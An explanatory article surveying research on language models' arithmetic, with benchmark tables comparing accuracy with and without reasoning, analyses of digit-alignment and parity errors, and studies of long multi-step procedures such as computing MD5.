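How well newer models do arithmetic depends heavily on how much they reason before answering. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested several models with reasoning at its maximum and again with it off or at its minimum. Each task had 500 problems, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits, many of them decimals. An answer counted as correct if it matched the true value to 15 significant digits.

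| Model | Adding, little or no reasoning | Adding, full reasoning | Multiplying, little or no reasoning | Multiplying, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

(Addition includes subtraction. Gemini still wrote about 100 tokens per problem at its lowest setting, so its scores there are not purely immediate answers.)

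The prompts forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the commercial models used them anyway, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

GPT-5 used an average of 21 tokens per addition problem without reasoning and 3,779 with it, or about 250 for each digit of a 15-digit number. Multiplication with reasoning took 8,749. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 89.4% on addition with only 708 tokens, so much of GPT-5's text probably went on checking or repeating steps. Kreitner and colleagues regard such reasoning as a crutch and propose encoding every number as a single token that contains its binary digits. With this encoding, small networks trained from scratch learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

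When models answer immediately, they still seem to use a mix of partial methods. In Bie and colleagues' test, most of the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made came from misaligning the numbers, in effect shifting one sideways before adding, as if 555,555 + 123,456 were 5,555,550 + 123,456. Small transformers that fail on long sums often have the same trouble working out which digits belong in the same column.

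Multiplication produces a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models that had only been pre-trained, including some from the Qwen family, on 16,991 multiplication problems. When the Qwen models got a lower digit wrong, they usually wrote another digit of the same parity, such as 6 or 2 instead of 4. Wrong higher digits tended to be off by one, as happens after a missed carry. Bolton and colleagues infer that the models track whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than which digit it is. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models represent numbers partly on a circle that repeats every two.

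Later models have improved quickly, at least on multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math*, three models had perfect scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32 of 35 answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got only ten. The test repeats seven fixed products five times each, so a model with a perfect score could still have an error rate of several per cent. To multiply by 8,901,234, OpenAI's earlier o3-mini rewrote it as 9,000,000 − 98,766, which relies on a general law of arithmetic rather than a remembered product.

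Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was almost perfect on Bie and colleagues' sums at all lengths up to 100 digits, usually by writing a short Python program. Its few mistakes came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how the network adds, because the Python program does the adding.

The symbol tests by Yan and colleagues and De Leeuw and colleagues only cover models up to early 2025. High scores on ordinary digits don't show that newer models would pass them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.81% on digits and still failed with letters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56% suggests that current reasoning models would do much better, but that is a guess until somebody repeats the test.

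### Hundreds of steps in a row

If written reasoning lets a model apply rules, its accuracy should hold up over long procedures, but the evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which models tracked the state of a simple abstract machine through a series of moves. Larger models did better on short runs but remained unstable on long ones. Accuracy fell sharply when one instruction contained two moves, though writing out the intermediate state partly offset the drop.

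*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested a much longer procedure, MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint by updating four large numbers over 64 rounds. There is no known way to guess the result, so a model has to carry out all 196 steps. In the basic version, ordinary software did the arithmetic, and gpt-oss-120b had to call the right function at each step and pass on the right numbers.

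Of 34 runs that produced a fingerprint through one provider, 21 were correct. If errors were independent, that would mean a mistake in about 0.25% of steps. Another 71 runs gave no answer because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted. Counting all of those as failures would raise the estimated error rate to about 0.8% of steps.

In a stricter version, a second copy of gpt-oss-120b replaced the software. It attempted each operation three times, and the majority answer was used. The two copies could then compute the fingerprint without a calculator. When a run failed, it was nearly always because the first copy had passed on a wrong number, and seldom because the second had miscalculated.

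In Panda and colleagues' test, the same model's accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points when procedures grew from five steps to 95. But Panda and colleagues gave the model the whole procedure at once and required a single final answer, while Pai and Xian's model handled one function call at a time. Pai and Xian also found that the model needed its earlier reasoning fed back to it at every step. Without this, the same weights usually failed within the first 24 steps. A score on a long procedure therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as on what the model has learned.

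Some failures were too regular to be random. Seven of the long runs skipped from round 39 to round 48, and none of the successful runs did. A model that followed the rule but made independent mistakes would lose its place at different points in different runs. This model could execute each round correctly, but it sometimes failed to move correctly from one round to the next, as did the models that Hu, Kang and colleagues trained on a single task.
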